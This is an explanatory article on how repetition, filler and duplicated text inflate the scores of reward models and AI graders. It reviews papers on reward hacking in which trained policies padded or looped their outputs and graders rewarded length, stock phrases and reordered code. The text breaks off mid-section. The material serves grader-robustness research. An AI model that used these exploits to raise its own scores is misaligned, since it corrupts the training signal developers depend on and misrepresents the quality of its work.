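# Repetition, filler and duplicated text as stress tests for reward models and AI graders

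## How graders score text, and what counts as padding

An automatic grader is a program that reads text and returns a score. Developers of AI language models use graders to rank finished models and to supply the signal that a model learns from in training. Graders replace human readers, who are too slow and expensive to do either at the scale developers need. A grader is good to the extent that its scores rise when, and only when, a reader would find the response better.

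Padding is text that adds length but no content, and it provides a simple way to test a reward model or AI grader. The tester makes a response longer without making it better, then has the grader score both versions. The padded version should never score higher. When it does, the gap is called score inflation, which does more harm in training than in ranking.

### Training against a grader

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many thousands of prompts, and the policy learns what counts as a good response only from the scores.

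*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization, calculates each response's "advantage". The algorithm subtracts the average score of all the responses to a prompt from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers and pads one of them. The grader gives 0.50 to the three plain answers and 0.51 to the padded one. The padded answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and the others about −0.58. If the grader had given the padded answer 0.90, its advantage would still be about 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

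In real groups, scores also differ because some answers are right and others wrong, and those differences will usually be much larger than an extra 0.01 for padding. But once the policy answers most prompts about as well as it can, fewer such differences remain, while padding still raises scores in every group. So the policy drifts towards whatever the grader overrates, even if the grader overrates it only slightly.

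Reward hacking means raising a grader's score without the improvement that the score should measure. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on mathematics problems, describe it as reward that keeps increasing while accuracy declines. They found that it typically took the form of very repetitive text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) explain that graders trained on human judgments usually learn from small datasets and pick up accidental patterns in them along with the real one. These accidental patterns make rankings somewhat less accurate, but they do more harm in training because the policy learns to exploit them.

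Many training set-ups penalize the model for straying from its starting point. The objective in Zhang and colleagues' paper subtracts β × KL(policy ‖ starting model). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under the policy than under the starting model. In the simplest version, which applies the penalty to the whole response, a text that has become a million times likelier gets a penalty of β × 13.8. Both Zhang and colleagues and Xin and colleagues set β to 0.001, which would make the penalty about 0.014. If padding raises a response's score by more than that, it still increases the objective.

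The penalty therefore applies equally to drift that improves the text and drift that doesn't. It may even be smaller for loops, because language models tend to give a high probability to continuing a phrase that has already been repeated several times. Once a loop is under way, the starting model would probably have continued it too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained against two of the graders ended in near-total repetition even though the objective included the penalty.

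### Four kinds of grader

The oldest design of the four in common use is the whole-response reward model. Developers take a language model, change its output from a next word to a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The usual training loss, which Wu and colleagues give in an equivalent form, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

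loss = −log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two responses score the same, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Only the difference counts, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with another score. The formula has no term for length or repetition, so whatever the model learns about them comes from the pairs. If people preferred the longer response more often, the model can learn a length bias.

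A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. It suits mathematics, where one wrong line can make everything after it wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, split each solution into steps at blank lines during training and had the grader score every step. Whether an extra step can raise the overall score depends largely on how the step scores are combined, by taking the lowest or by adding them up.

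An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a research question, a long AI-written report and a page of criteria. They asked it for reasons and five scores from 0 to 4: comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality. Redundancy appears only in the scale for clarity, which covers clear and fluent expression. Other judges compare two responses instead of scoring one. The developer puts the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, into a template and reads the preference from the probabilities that the model gives to the letters "A" and "B".

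The last design is the rubric grader, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. The score is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric for the question "Why does ice float?" might give two points for saying that water expands as it freezes and two for saying that ice is less dense than water. Criteria can also carry negative weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used something close to this when they trained models to answer questions about images. A correct answer earned 1. A second model then looked for four faults and took off 0.05 for needless repetition, 0.05 for working notes left in the answer, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.02 for reasoning that supports nothing, up to a limit of 0.1. A correct but repetitive answer thus earned 0.95, and a wrong one earned 0 however tidy it was. (To save computing,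 the second model checked only about 60% of responses, at random.)

### Five kinds of padding

One answer to the earlier ice question is "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes. That makes ice less dense than the water below." There are five ways to make this answer longer without improving it.

A loop is a short phrase or step repeated many times in a row. Here the answer might end "less dense than the water below than the water below than the water below", and so on for six rounds. In one real sample from Zhang and colleagues, a policy reached the end of a problem about arithmetic sequences, began to repeat "Let's solve the first 9 terms", and ended up writing lines that read only "Let" or "Let9". In a sample from Xin and colleagues, the repeated unit was much longer. The policy wrote that it would solve the problem step by step again, wrote out the same equations with the same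 result, and then did so once more. A loop deserves a lower score than the original because it is a malfunction, and a reader would treat it as one.

A duplicate is a word-for-word copy of a passage or of the whole response, so here the two sentences would appear twice. Duplication also deserves a lower score, though perhaps not much lower, because it wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time, or slightly more if the reader doesn't recognize the copy and looks for a difference.

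Restatement repeats the same content in other words, as in "Put differently, frozen water takes up more room and so weighs less for its size, which keeps it on top." A text with one such sentence added can score the same as the original, since a second wording sometimes helps a reader who didn't follow the first. Three or four more would deserve a lower score. Fan and colleagues describe restatement in long AI-written reports, where the system leans on a few sources and recycles them from section to section with small changes of phrasing or framing.

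Filler is text so general that it would fit almost any response. For example, "Understanding this topic can help us appreciate the world around us" could close an answer about ice, tax law or the history of Peru. One such sentence does too little harm to change a response's score, but a whole paragraph of them warrants a lower score.

Pasted text is material from elsewhere that is irrelevant to the question, such as "The museum opens at nine, and visitors can buy tickets at the door." An answer that contains it deserves a lower score, because the reader has to work out that the text does not belong and may then trust the rest of the answer less.

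None of the five padded versions should score higher than the original. This follows the reasoning of Wu and colleagues, who hold that a reward model should give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, but add that a change can keep the meaning and still make the style worse, which would justify a lower score. How much lower a padded response should score, if at all, is a matter of taste, and a grader that takes off 0.1 for a duplicate is not clearly better or worse than one that takes off 0.3. One large exception is a grader that only checks the final answer, which should give all five padded versions exactly the same score as the original, as long as the final answer is still there to find.

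### Hard cases

All five definitions depend on whether the added text has content, which depends on what the user asked for. A workable test is to delete the suspect passage and check whether a reader who made that request would lose anything.

Whether a closing summary is padding depends on the length of the text. After a two-sentence answer it only repeats what was just said, but many people read the summary at the end of a forty-page report first, so deleting it would make the report much less useful. Both sets of judge instructions discussed below allow for closing summaries. Wang and colleagues exempt one closing restatement that leads naturally to the final answer, and Fan and colleagues leave a report's first and last paragraphs out of their redundancy check because some repetition is acceptable there.

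A poem's refrain is easier to distinguish from padding. A villanelle has 19 lines and two refrains, each of which appears four times, so six of its lines repeat earlier ones. The form requires those repeats, so a user who asks for a villanelle is asking for them.

A repeated safety warning may or may not be padding. Someone following instructions for rewiring a house may well start at step 6, so "switch off the power at the mains" belongs at the start of each job that needs it. Repeating the warning three times in a row before step 1 is padding. For warnings like this, the deletion test has to account for readers who start in the middle as well as those who start at the beginning.

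Items in a list can look alike without being padding, as in "Bus 4 leaves from stop A. Bus 7 leaves from stop B. Bus 9 leaves from stop C." Each sentence shares four of its six words with the others but gives the stop for a different bus. Wang and colleagues explicitly exempt such lists, provided that the items differ in substance. Automatic counts of repetition handle this case worst, as the figures below show.

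### Length, repetition and stock phrases

Length bias and rewarding repetition are separate faults, though people often treat them as one. A grader with a length bias scores longer responses higher at equal quality, whatever the extra words are. A grader that rewards repetition gives points for the repeats themselves. A reward model might therefore score long answers higher and still mark down an obvious loop, while a process reward model with no general length bias might give full marks to a correct step each time it appears.

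Comparing padded texts of the same length can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of length. The six-round loop and the restatement above both bring the ice answer from 17 words to 37, so a grader that responds only to length would raise the two scores by the same amount. If the loop raises the score and the restatement does not, the gain comes from repetition.

Longer text does not always score higher. Fan and colleagues compared reports from four commercial research systems. Gemini's reports were the longest, averaging about 9,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had the lowest score for overall quality, 2.93 out of 4, despite good marks on several of the separate criteria. The researchers suspect that the judge penalized very long reports, but Gemini's reports were also the most redundant of the four and may have deserved the low score.

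Repetition across responses is a separate problem from repetition within one. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of everything a standard chatbot of the time produced on a set of film dialogue. None of these replies contains any repetition by itself, so neither a grader that scores one response at a time nor a padding test on single responses will detect the pattern.

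### Counting repeats

The usual measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas in their present form:

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Repetition-n = 1 − Distinct-n

Repeat score = the larger of Repetition-2 and Repetition-3

The text "the cat sat the cat sat" has 5 two-word runs: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat the", "the cat" and "cat sat". Three of them are different, so Distinct-2 is 0.6 and Repetition-2 is 0.4. It has 4 three-word runs: "the cat sat", "cat sat the", "sat the cat" and "the cat sat". Three are different, so Repetition-3 is 0.25. The repeat score is the larger of the two repetition figures, 0.4. As a loop continues, the total number of runs grows but the number of different runs stays fixed, so the score climbs towards 1.

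Published Distinct-n figures are not always comparable, because the definition has changed. Li and colleagues, who introduced the measure, divided the number of different pairs by the total number of words, which for the cat text gives 3/6, or 0.5. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) divides by the number of n-grams instead. Both papers pool all of a system's responses before counting, to catch stock replies. Pooling can change the score, so a Distinct-n figure means little unless the report states which responses were pooled. For example, three separate replies of "I don't know" each have a Distinct-2 of 1, but together they contain only two different pairs out of six, so their pooled Distinct-2 is 0.33.

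Another measure is the longest repeated substring, which is the longest stretch of text that occurs at least twice, as a share of the whole. In the cat text it is "the cat sat", three words of six, or 0.5. Xin and colleagues used this ratio to watch for repetition during training. It works well on exact copies, but one changed word can lower it sharply. Changing the ninth word in the second copy of the 17-word ice answer cuts the longest repeated stretch from 17 words to 8.

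The table shows both measures for the ice answer, its five padded versions and the bus list. The calculations count only words, ignore punctuation and capitalization, and allow the two copies of a repeated stretch to overlap.

| Text | Words | Repeat score | Longest repeated stretch, share of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ice answer | 17 | 0 | 0.06 |
| With loop | 37 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
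| With duplicate | 34 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| With restatement | 37 | 0 | 0.03 |
| With filler | 28 | 0 | 0.04 |
| With pasted text | 30 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Bus list | 18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Loops and duplicates have high repeat scores. Restatement, filler and pasted text all score zero, the same as the original, because they use new words and the formula compares only words. For example, "less dense" and "weighs less for its size" share no two-word run. The bus list scores 0.24 even though it contains no padding, so any cut-off strict enough to catch mild copying will also flag some lists without padding.

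Text length and excluded material both make the counts harder to interpret. Common pairs such as "of the" recur in any long text, so the repeat score of good prose tends to rise with length, and a cut-off that suits a paragraph will be too strict for a report. Zhang and colleagues remove code blocks and formulas before they count. This avoids false alarms in mathematics, where the same expression has to recur, but it would also remove most of a response that repeated only equations.

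### Rating repeated meaning

To catch restatement, a grader has to compare meanings, which in practice means asking a language model. Two sets of published instructions show how researchers do this.

Fan and colleagues observed that a judge reading a complete report often misses subtle redundancy, so they split the report into paragraphs and show the judge two at a time. The judge scores each pair from 4 (almost no repetition) to 0 (nearly everything repeated). Under the instructions, restating a viewpoint, example or conclusion counts as repetition even if the wording changes, but extending another paragraph or using one example to explain two different ideas does not. In the worked examples that set the scale, two identical paragraphs about teamwork get 0, the same paragraph paired with a close paraphrase gets 1, and two paragraphs that both mention the Boston Marathon, one on physical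 endurance and the other on mental resilience, get 3. A report's score is the average over its pairs, with at most 30 pairs per report because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs.

That average can hide serious repetition. Ten paragraphs make 45 pairs. If one paragraph is an exact copy of another and the rest are independent, one pair scores 0, the other 44 score 4, and the report gets 3.91. A loop inside a single paragraph may not lower the score at all, because the judge only looks for overlap between paragraphs. The evidence that the scores match human opinion is also weaker than it looks. On 120 reports, the judge's redundancy score differed from the average of three experts by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 4. That is more than half the distance between the best and worst of the four commercial systems, which scored between 3.15 and 3.71. The researchers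 had also adjusted the wording of the judge's instructions to fit those same 120 reports, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower.

Wang and colleagues have the judge read the whole response and decide, yes or no, whether it needlessly repeats a sentence, meaning, structure or conclusion in a way that harms efficiency or readability. The typical forms listed in the instructions are a conclusion repeated under "analysis", "verification", "summary" and "final answer" with nothing new, paragraphs that paraphrase one another, and reasoning that keeps returning to the same candidates. In one of their examples, an answer names a painting and its artist in a heading, then repeats both in a "Basic Information" list. Limited emphasis, a single useful self-correction and length by itself do not count as faults.

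The two sets of instructions can disagree about the same text. If the "Put differently" sentence comes at the end of the ice answer, Wang and colleagues' rules allow it as one closing restatement. If it is a separate paragraph in the middle of a report that has already explained why ice floats, that paragraph and the earlier explanation would score near 1 as a pair on Fan and colleagues' scale. Neither judgment is unreasonable, but test designers who use restatement need to state which standard they are applying.

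Wang and colleagues tested several candidate judges against human labels on 2,500 responses. Hy3, a model that worked from the text alone, flagged 81% of the responses that people had marked as repetitive, and 84% of its repetition flags were correct. Only 49% of its contradiction flags were correct, so repetition is among the easier faults to judge. But the researchers had chosen the responses so that about 70% would show at least one of the four faults. Repetition is rarer in ordinary text, so a larger share of the same judge's repetition flags would be wrong there.

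## Graders that give one score to the whole response

A grader can score a whole response using either the probability a language model assigns to the text or a reward model trained on people's preferences. Repetitive loops can raise the probability score, and researchers understand fairly well why. Preference reward models don't necessarily have this flaw, but they have often rewarded length, and policies trained against them have come to write verbose, formulaic text.

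### Scoring text by its probability

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. A likelihood grader averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words in the response. These logarithms are never above zero, and higher scores are better, so −1 is a better score than −2. The assumption behind the method is that good writing is easy to predict.

Repeated text is even easier to predict. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. They repeated sentences up to 100 times, fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters, and recorded the probability of each word in each copy. More than 90% of the words already had a higher probability in the first copy than in the original sentence. The average probability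 kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Strings of random words showed the same pattern, though the probabilities rose faster for ordinary sentences.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to find an earlier passage that matches the latest words and copy what came next. This shortcut often works because names and set phrases recur in any long text. Whole sentences repeated back to back are rare in human writing (about 0.02% in the Wikipedia text the researchers used), so the training data probably contains too few for the model to learn when to stop copying. Each copy adds another matching passage, which makes the next copy more probable.

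Averaging the per-word scores can raise a response's score when it repeats words. Suppose a 20-word sentence averages −2 per word, for a total of −40. Adding 40 repeated words at −0.5 each lowers the total to −60 but raises the average to −1, because there are now 60 words.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested graders on human-written texts after appending 10, 20 or 30 more copies of each text's last four words. Several of the graders were versions of BARTScore, which can measure either the probability of the output given a human-written reference or the probability of the reference given the output. For translations, the researchers used the average of the two. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

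| Grader and text | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARTScore, translations, both directions | −2.168 | −1.889 | −1.721 | −1.652 |
| The same, with extra training on paraphrases | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |
| BARTScore, summaries, probability of the summary | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| BARTScore, summaries, probability of the reference | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
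| GPT-2 perplexity with the sign reversed, encyclopedia paragraphs | −21.81 | −15.48 | −10.70 | −8.08 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Most of the translations were single sentences, so 30 copies added 120 words of nonsense to one sentence and raised its BARTScore by about half a point. With the version that had extra training on paraphrases, padded translations scored lower than the originals at 10 copies and higher only at 20, so a test that stopped at 10 would have missed the problem. The score for the probability of the reference hardly changed, because the padded text is only the input for that score and the grader doesn't average over its words.

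The GPT-2 row shows that the copies were very easy to predict. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log probability, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. For paragraphs of about 256 tokens, perplexity would have fallen from 21.8 to roughly 14.4, 10.5 and 8.2 if GPT-2 had predicted every copied word with complete certainty. The measured values were 15.5, 10.7 and 8.1, so GPT-2 must have given most of the copied words a probability close to 1. RoBERTa, which predicts each word from the words on both sides, also gave looped text better scores.

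Likelihood-based scores are also too high for text made of stock phrases. He et al. strung together common four-word phrases, such as "in the middle of", in random order. Sequences built from the ten most common phrases had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs.

One fix is to add up the log probabilities instead of averaging them, since each extra word can then only lower the score. The researchers tested this against a different trick, submitting the whole source article as its own summary. With averaging, the copied article scored −0.37 and the human summary scored −1.38, so the copy won. With addition, the copy scored −166 and lost to the human summary, which scored −83. But addition also favours summaries that are too short.

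Developers build reward models from language models, but a reward model doesn't necessarily have the same weakness, because neither its score nor its training loss uses word probabilities. It can learn to give loops lower scores if some of the rejected responses in its training data contain them. If none of the training responses contain a loop, the score it gives one is largely arbitrary.

BLEURT, a metric trained to predict people's ratings of translations, scored all three looped versions below the original. This hints that training on human judgments may help graders penalize loops. But BLEURT's score rose from 0.666 to 0.689 as the loop grew from 10 copies to 30, so it didn't penalize longer loops more.

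### How length comes to stand for quality

Preference data contain few repetitive loops but many long answers that beat short ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets from the early years of this kind of training. One held human judgments of answers to general questions, another held technical answers ranked by upvotes, and the third held conversations in which a language model had written both the better and the worse reply. In all three, the preferred response was slightly more likely to be the longer one. The reward models learned a strong link between length and score from this slight imbalance, with correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

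Training with the Bradley–Terry loss can make a reward model favor longer responses. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of comparisons and the model can't yet tell good answers from bad. Giving the longer response a bonus of 0.2 cuts the average loss from 0.693 to 0.688. The gain is tiny, but length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so the bonus is among the first things the model can learn. If it learns little else, differences in length will account for most of the differences in its scores.

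That seems to have happened with the general questions. The reward model agreed with people on 61.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared and agreement fell to 52.6%. Balancing may also have left less data to train on, which could explain part of the fall.

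The researchers then trained policies against these reward models. Answers to general questions grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, and conversational replies from 59 to 94. To see how much of the extra reward came from length, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for about 2% of the total gain for general questions (0.02 out of 0.82), 27% for conversations, and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

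They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length ÷ target − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. A panel of LLM judges compared the trained policies with the starting model. Policies trained on the length reward won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, and policies trained against real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

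Other results from the same experiment suggest that the judges were responding to something besides length. On the general questions, the length-trained policy wrote 118 tokens on average, only 18 more than the starting model. Two other methods produced longer answers but won less often than the length-trained policy. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Training on length without the KL penalty for straying from the starting model gave 167 tokens and won 53%.

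Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept their policy from repeating itself. Repetitive text would probably be unlikely under the starting model, so the policy had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively. Loops have been found to become more probable as they go on, but starting one is still unlikely, so the penalty falls mainly on the first few copies. Singhal and colleagues also used a penalty 40 times stronger than the one in the mathematics runs by Zhang and colleagues, where some policies did end in loops. At a strength of 0.04, a response that is a million times more likely under the trained policy than under the starting model loses about 0.55, which is more than half of the maximum length reward.

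None of these experiments measured score inflation. Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score in ordinary responses doesn't show how adding empty text to an otherwise unchanged answer would affect its score.

### What ranking tests can detect

Wu and colleagues added empty text to fixed answers. They built their benchmark, reWordBench, from pairs in which one response is known to be better. They changed the text and checked how often the grader still scored the better response higher. They tested ten graders that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were reward models and three were language models trained to choose between two responses.

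In one test, the researchers added strings to the prompt and to both responses. Each string had five phrases, each chosen at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true". Another test used pairs of Python programs, one correct and one wrong. The researchers pasted the wrong program after the correct one, and the correct program after the wrong one. The original code always ended in a return statement, so the pasted code never ran and the originally correct response was still the better one. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after each change.

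| Grader | Empty phrases added | Other program pasted at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% → 87% | 96% → 47% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 87% | 96% → 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 85% | 93% → 15% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% → 82% | 86% → 13% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 83% | 70% → 21% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% → 87% | 96% → 39% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% → 79% | 80% → 49% |
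| Skywork-Critic-8B (chooses between two) | 90% → 89% | 97% → 62% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (chooses between two) | 93% → 92% | 99% → 49% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B (chooses between two) | 89% → 89% | 98% → 81% |

The empty phrases did little harm to accuracy. Nine graders lost between 0 and 7 points, and QRM became more accurate, probably as an accident of how it reacts to odd text.

The pasted code had a much larger effect. Both responses then contain both programs and differ only in the order of the programs, so a grader that ignored order would be right half the time. Accuracy for four of the ten graders fell to between 13% and 39%. These four usually gave the higher score to the response with the wrong program first and the correct one last, even though only the first program runs. Most likely, they give too much weight to the end of a response.

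Neither column shows whether padding raised any score. If a grader gives two responses 2 and 1, and padding lifts them to 5 and 4, the ranking is unchanged and accuracy stays perfect. If padding instead lowers scores of 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.0 and 1.1, the ranking flips and accuracy falls, even though the grader was right to lower both scores. Wu and colleagues measured rankings because a good grader may rightly lower the score of an altered response. They note that some changes barely affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a great deal. Those movements would matter in training, where the policy can pad one response and leave another alone.

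They also made rankings steadier by training a reward model on responses together with paraphrases of them, with a penalty equal to ten times the squared difference between the two scores. Averaged over all the changes in the benchmark, the loss of accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, although the training had included only paraphrases. Accuracy on the unaltered chat pairs dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. A developer could use the same method with padded copies in place of paraphrases, but it would teach the model to score a padded copy the same as the original, which is about right for one sentence of filler but too generous for text that repeats in a loop.

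### Training runs that ended in verbose text

Training against a reward model is a harsher test than any fixed set of altered responses, because training keeps pushing the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy of 2 billion parameters against a reward model that matched the preference labels on about 70% of test pairs. They used proximal policy optimization, a training algorithm in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward.

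With standard training, the reward kept rising while the responses got much worse. After one pass through the training data, an LLM judge preferred the policy to its starting model in only 0.37% of comparisons. Fu and colleagues describe three problems in the text: inserting high-scoring words into incoherent sentences, writing far too much, and staying on the topic without answering the question. A user who wanted slides on chip design in aerospace got lines about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Another user asked a policy trained on different data to compare the cost of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. Most of the answer was filler by the definitions used here, because it praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing the costs.

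The researchers compared several remedies, including ODIN, a 2024 method for reducing length bias. An ODIN reward model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with the length of the response and the other trained to be uncorrelated with it. The policy then learns only from the uncorrelated output. In principle, this removes the bonus for length and keeps the rest of the score.

| Training method | Wins against starting model, adjusted for length | Response length relative to starting model | Score on MT-Bench (out of 10) |
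| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50% | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Standard reward | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ODIN | 0% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Average of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.1 |

ODIN produced the longest responses of any method in the comparison. Its quality score was meant to be independent of length on responses like those it was trained on, but a policy optimized against that score soon writes text unlike any of them. The result comes from one small model in a set-up where standard training also collapsed, so it doesn't prove that ODIN fails in general. But it does show that removing a correlation from the training data doesn't guarantee that a policy won't learn to exploit it.

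The most successful remedy left the reward model alone and changed how much its high scores were worth. The researchers call it Preference as Reward:

training reward = σ( score of the response − score of a reference response )

The reference response comes from the starting model. Raising a response's lead over it from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the training reward, while raising the lead from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. Padding that gains two points therefore adds very little reward once a response already scores well. This suits the reward model's failure, because its scores stopped agreeing with the judge's verdicts once the policy's predicted chance of being preferred passed about 0.8.

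The remedy helped less with group relative policy optimization. Fu and colleagues think this is because that algorithm has no critic to stabilize. Another possible reason is that it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences and so undoes some of the flattening.

### A list of penalties that kept growing

A larger and more recent experiment found subtler kinds of padding. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. Each run used a preference reward model and lasted 200 steps. The reward rose throughout, but scores from an LLM judge on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. The counselling score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to a final 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the story score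 from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100.

Both policies developed stock patterns. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits become visible only across many responses. The researchers also ran a version in which the policy wrote up to four replies in the same conversation and the reward model had access to the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

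Their remedy is a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores, looks for recurring flaws in the high-scoring ones, and may add one new penalty to the list. An LLM judge checks every response against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

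During the counselling run, the language model wrote 20 penalties, most of them for wordiness. One applies to replies that restate what the patient said for three or more sentences before asking a question. Others cover empty openers, repeated reassurance and unrequested explanations. The story penalties include ones for repeated epilogues that only restate the theme and for repeating a line from the prompt word for word as a refrain. Without the penalties, more than 90% of the final counselling replies had at least one of the 20 faults, and the average reply had more than four.

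The list of penalties tended to grow because the most common habits became rarer but did not disappear, while new ones kept appearing as late as step 187. Some of the new habits look like old ones in a different form. Penalties from steps 25, 57, 162 and 177 all target long explanations of why an exercise works, even though a separate check was supposed to reject duplicates. Either the policy kept producing new versions of the same explanation, or the check was too lenient. The penalties still helped. The final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the best scores reached without them.

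Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed faults and the other had at least one, and retrained the counselling model on these and its original 30,000 or so examples. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy trained against it went through the same rise and fall. The retraining doesn't seem to have fixed even the faults it targeted. The researchers describe the faults in that run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but restating the patient's words, asking several questions at once and explaining the clinical reasoning appear on both lists.

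These lists are weaker evidence than a padding test. A language model produced them by comparing high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, so they show that restatement and filler were correlated with high scores, but not how much a restatement would add to the score of an otherwise identical reply.

Neither the lists nor the three habits that Fu and colleagues describe include loops or full duplicates. The nearest case is the refrain taken from the prompt. This absence does not show that preference reward models reliably mark down broken text. The reward model in Fu and colleagues' experiment gave high scores to meaningless strings of technical words. The language model also found malformed words and stray foreign characters in the middle of sentences in high-scoring stories, and one of the story penalties covers these errors.

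## Graders that score each step and add up the scores

Loops are a common result of training against a process reward model, though they did not appear in the training runs against preference reward models. A process reward model usually scores each step from 0 to 1, and reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of these scores. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective for step-level rewards as such a sum.

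Suppose a solution has four steps, and the grader gives them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, for a total of 3.85. The policy then adds thirty empty steps. Each gets a low score of 0.13, but together they add 3.90, which roughly doubles the total to 7.75. Adding thirty copies of the second step instead would raise the total to 32.95, because each copy is as correct as the original step and would also score 0.97.

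### Why empty steps earn points

A process reward model learns to predict whether a step is wrong, and an empty step usually isn't wrong. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled their training data automatically by cutting each solution off after a given step and having a larger model finish it eight times. The step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that reads only "Step done." would often pass this test, because it doesn't stop the larger model from solving the problem.

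Human labels can have the same gap. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on a dataset in which people had marked each step for correctness, then ran it on *PRMBench* (2025), a set of tests for process reward models. One of the tests inserts a redundant step into a sound chain of reasoning, and the grader should mark that step down. Cheng and colleagues' grader scored 70.2 on soundness, the group of tests about faulty reasoning, but 52.2 on simplicity, the group that covers redundant and circular steps. Four of the five graders in their comparison did worse on simplicity than on soundness.

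### A policy that learned to write empty steps

Gao and colleagues showed how this gap affects training. They used proximal policy optimization to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, then tested it on the MATH benchmark. During training, a correct final answer earned 5 points. In one version of the experiment, the model also earned the sum of its step scores.

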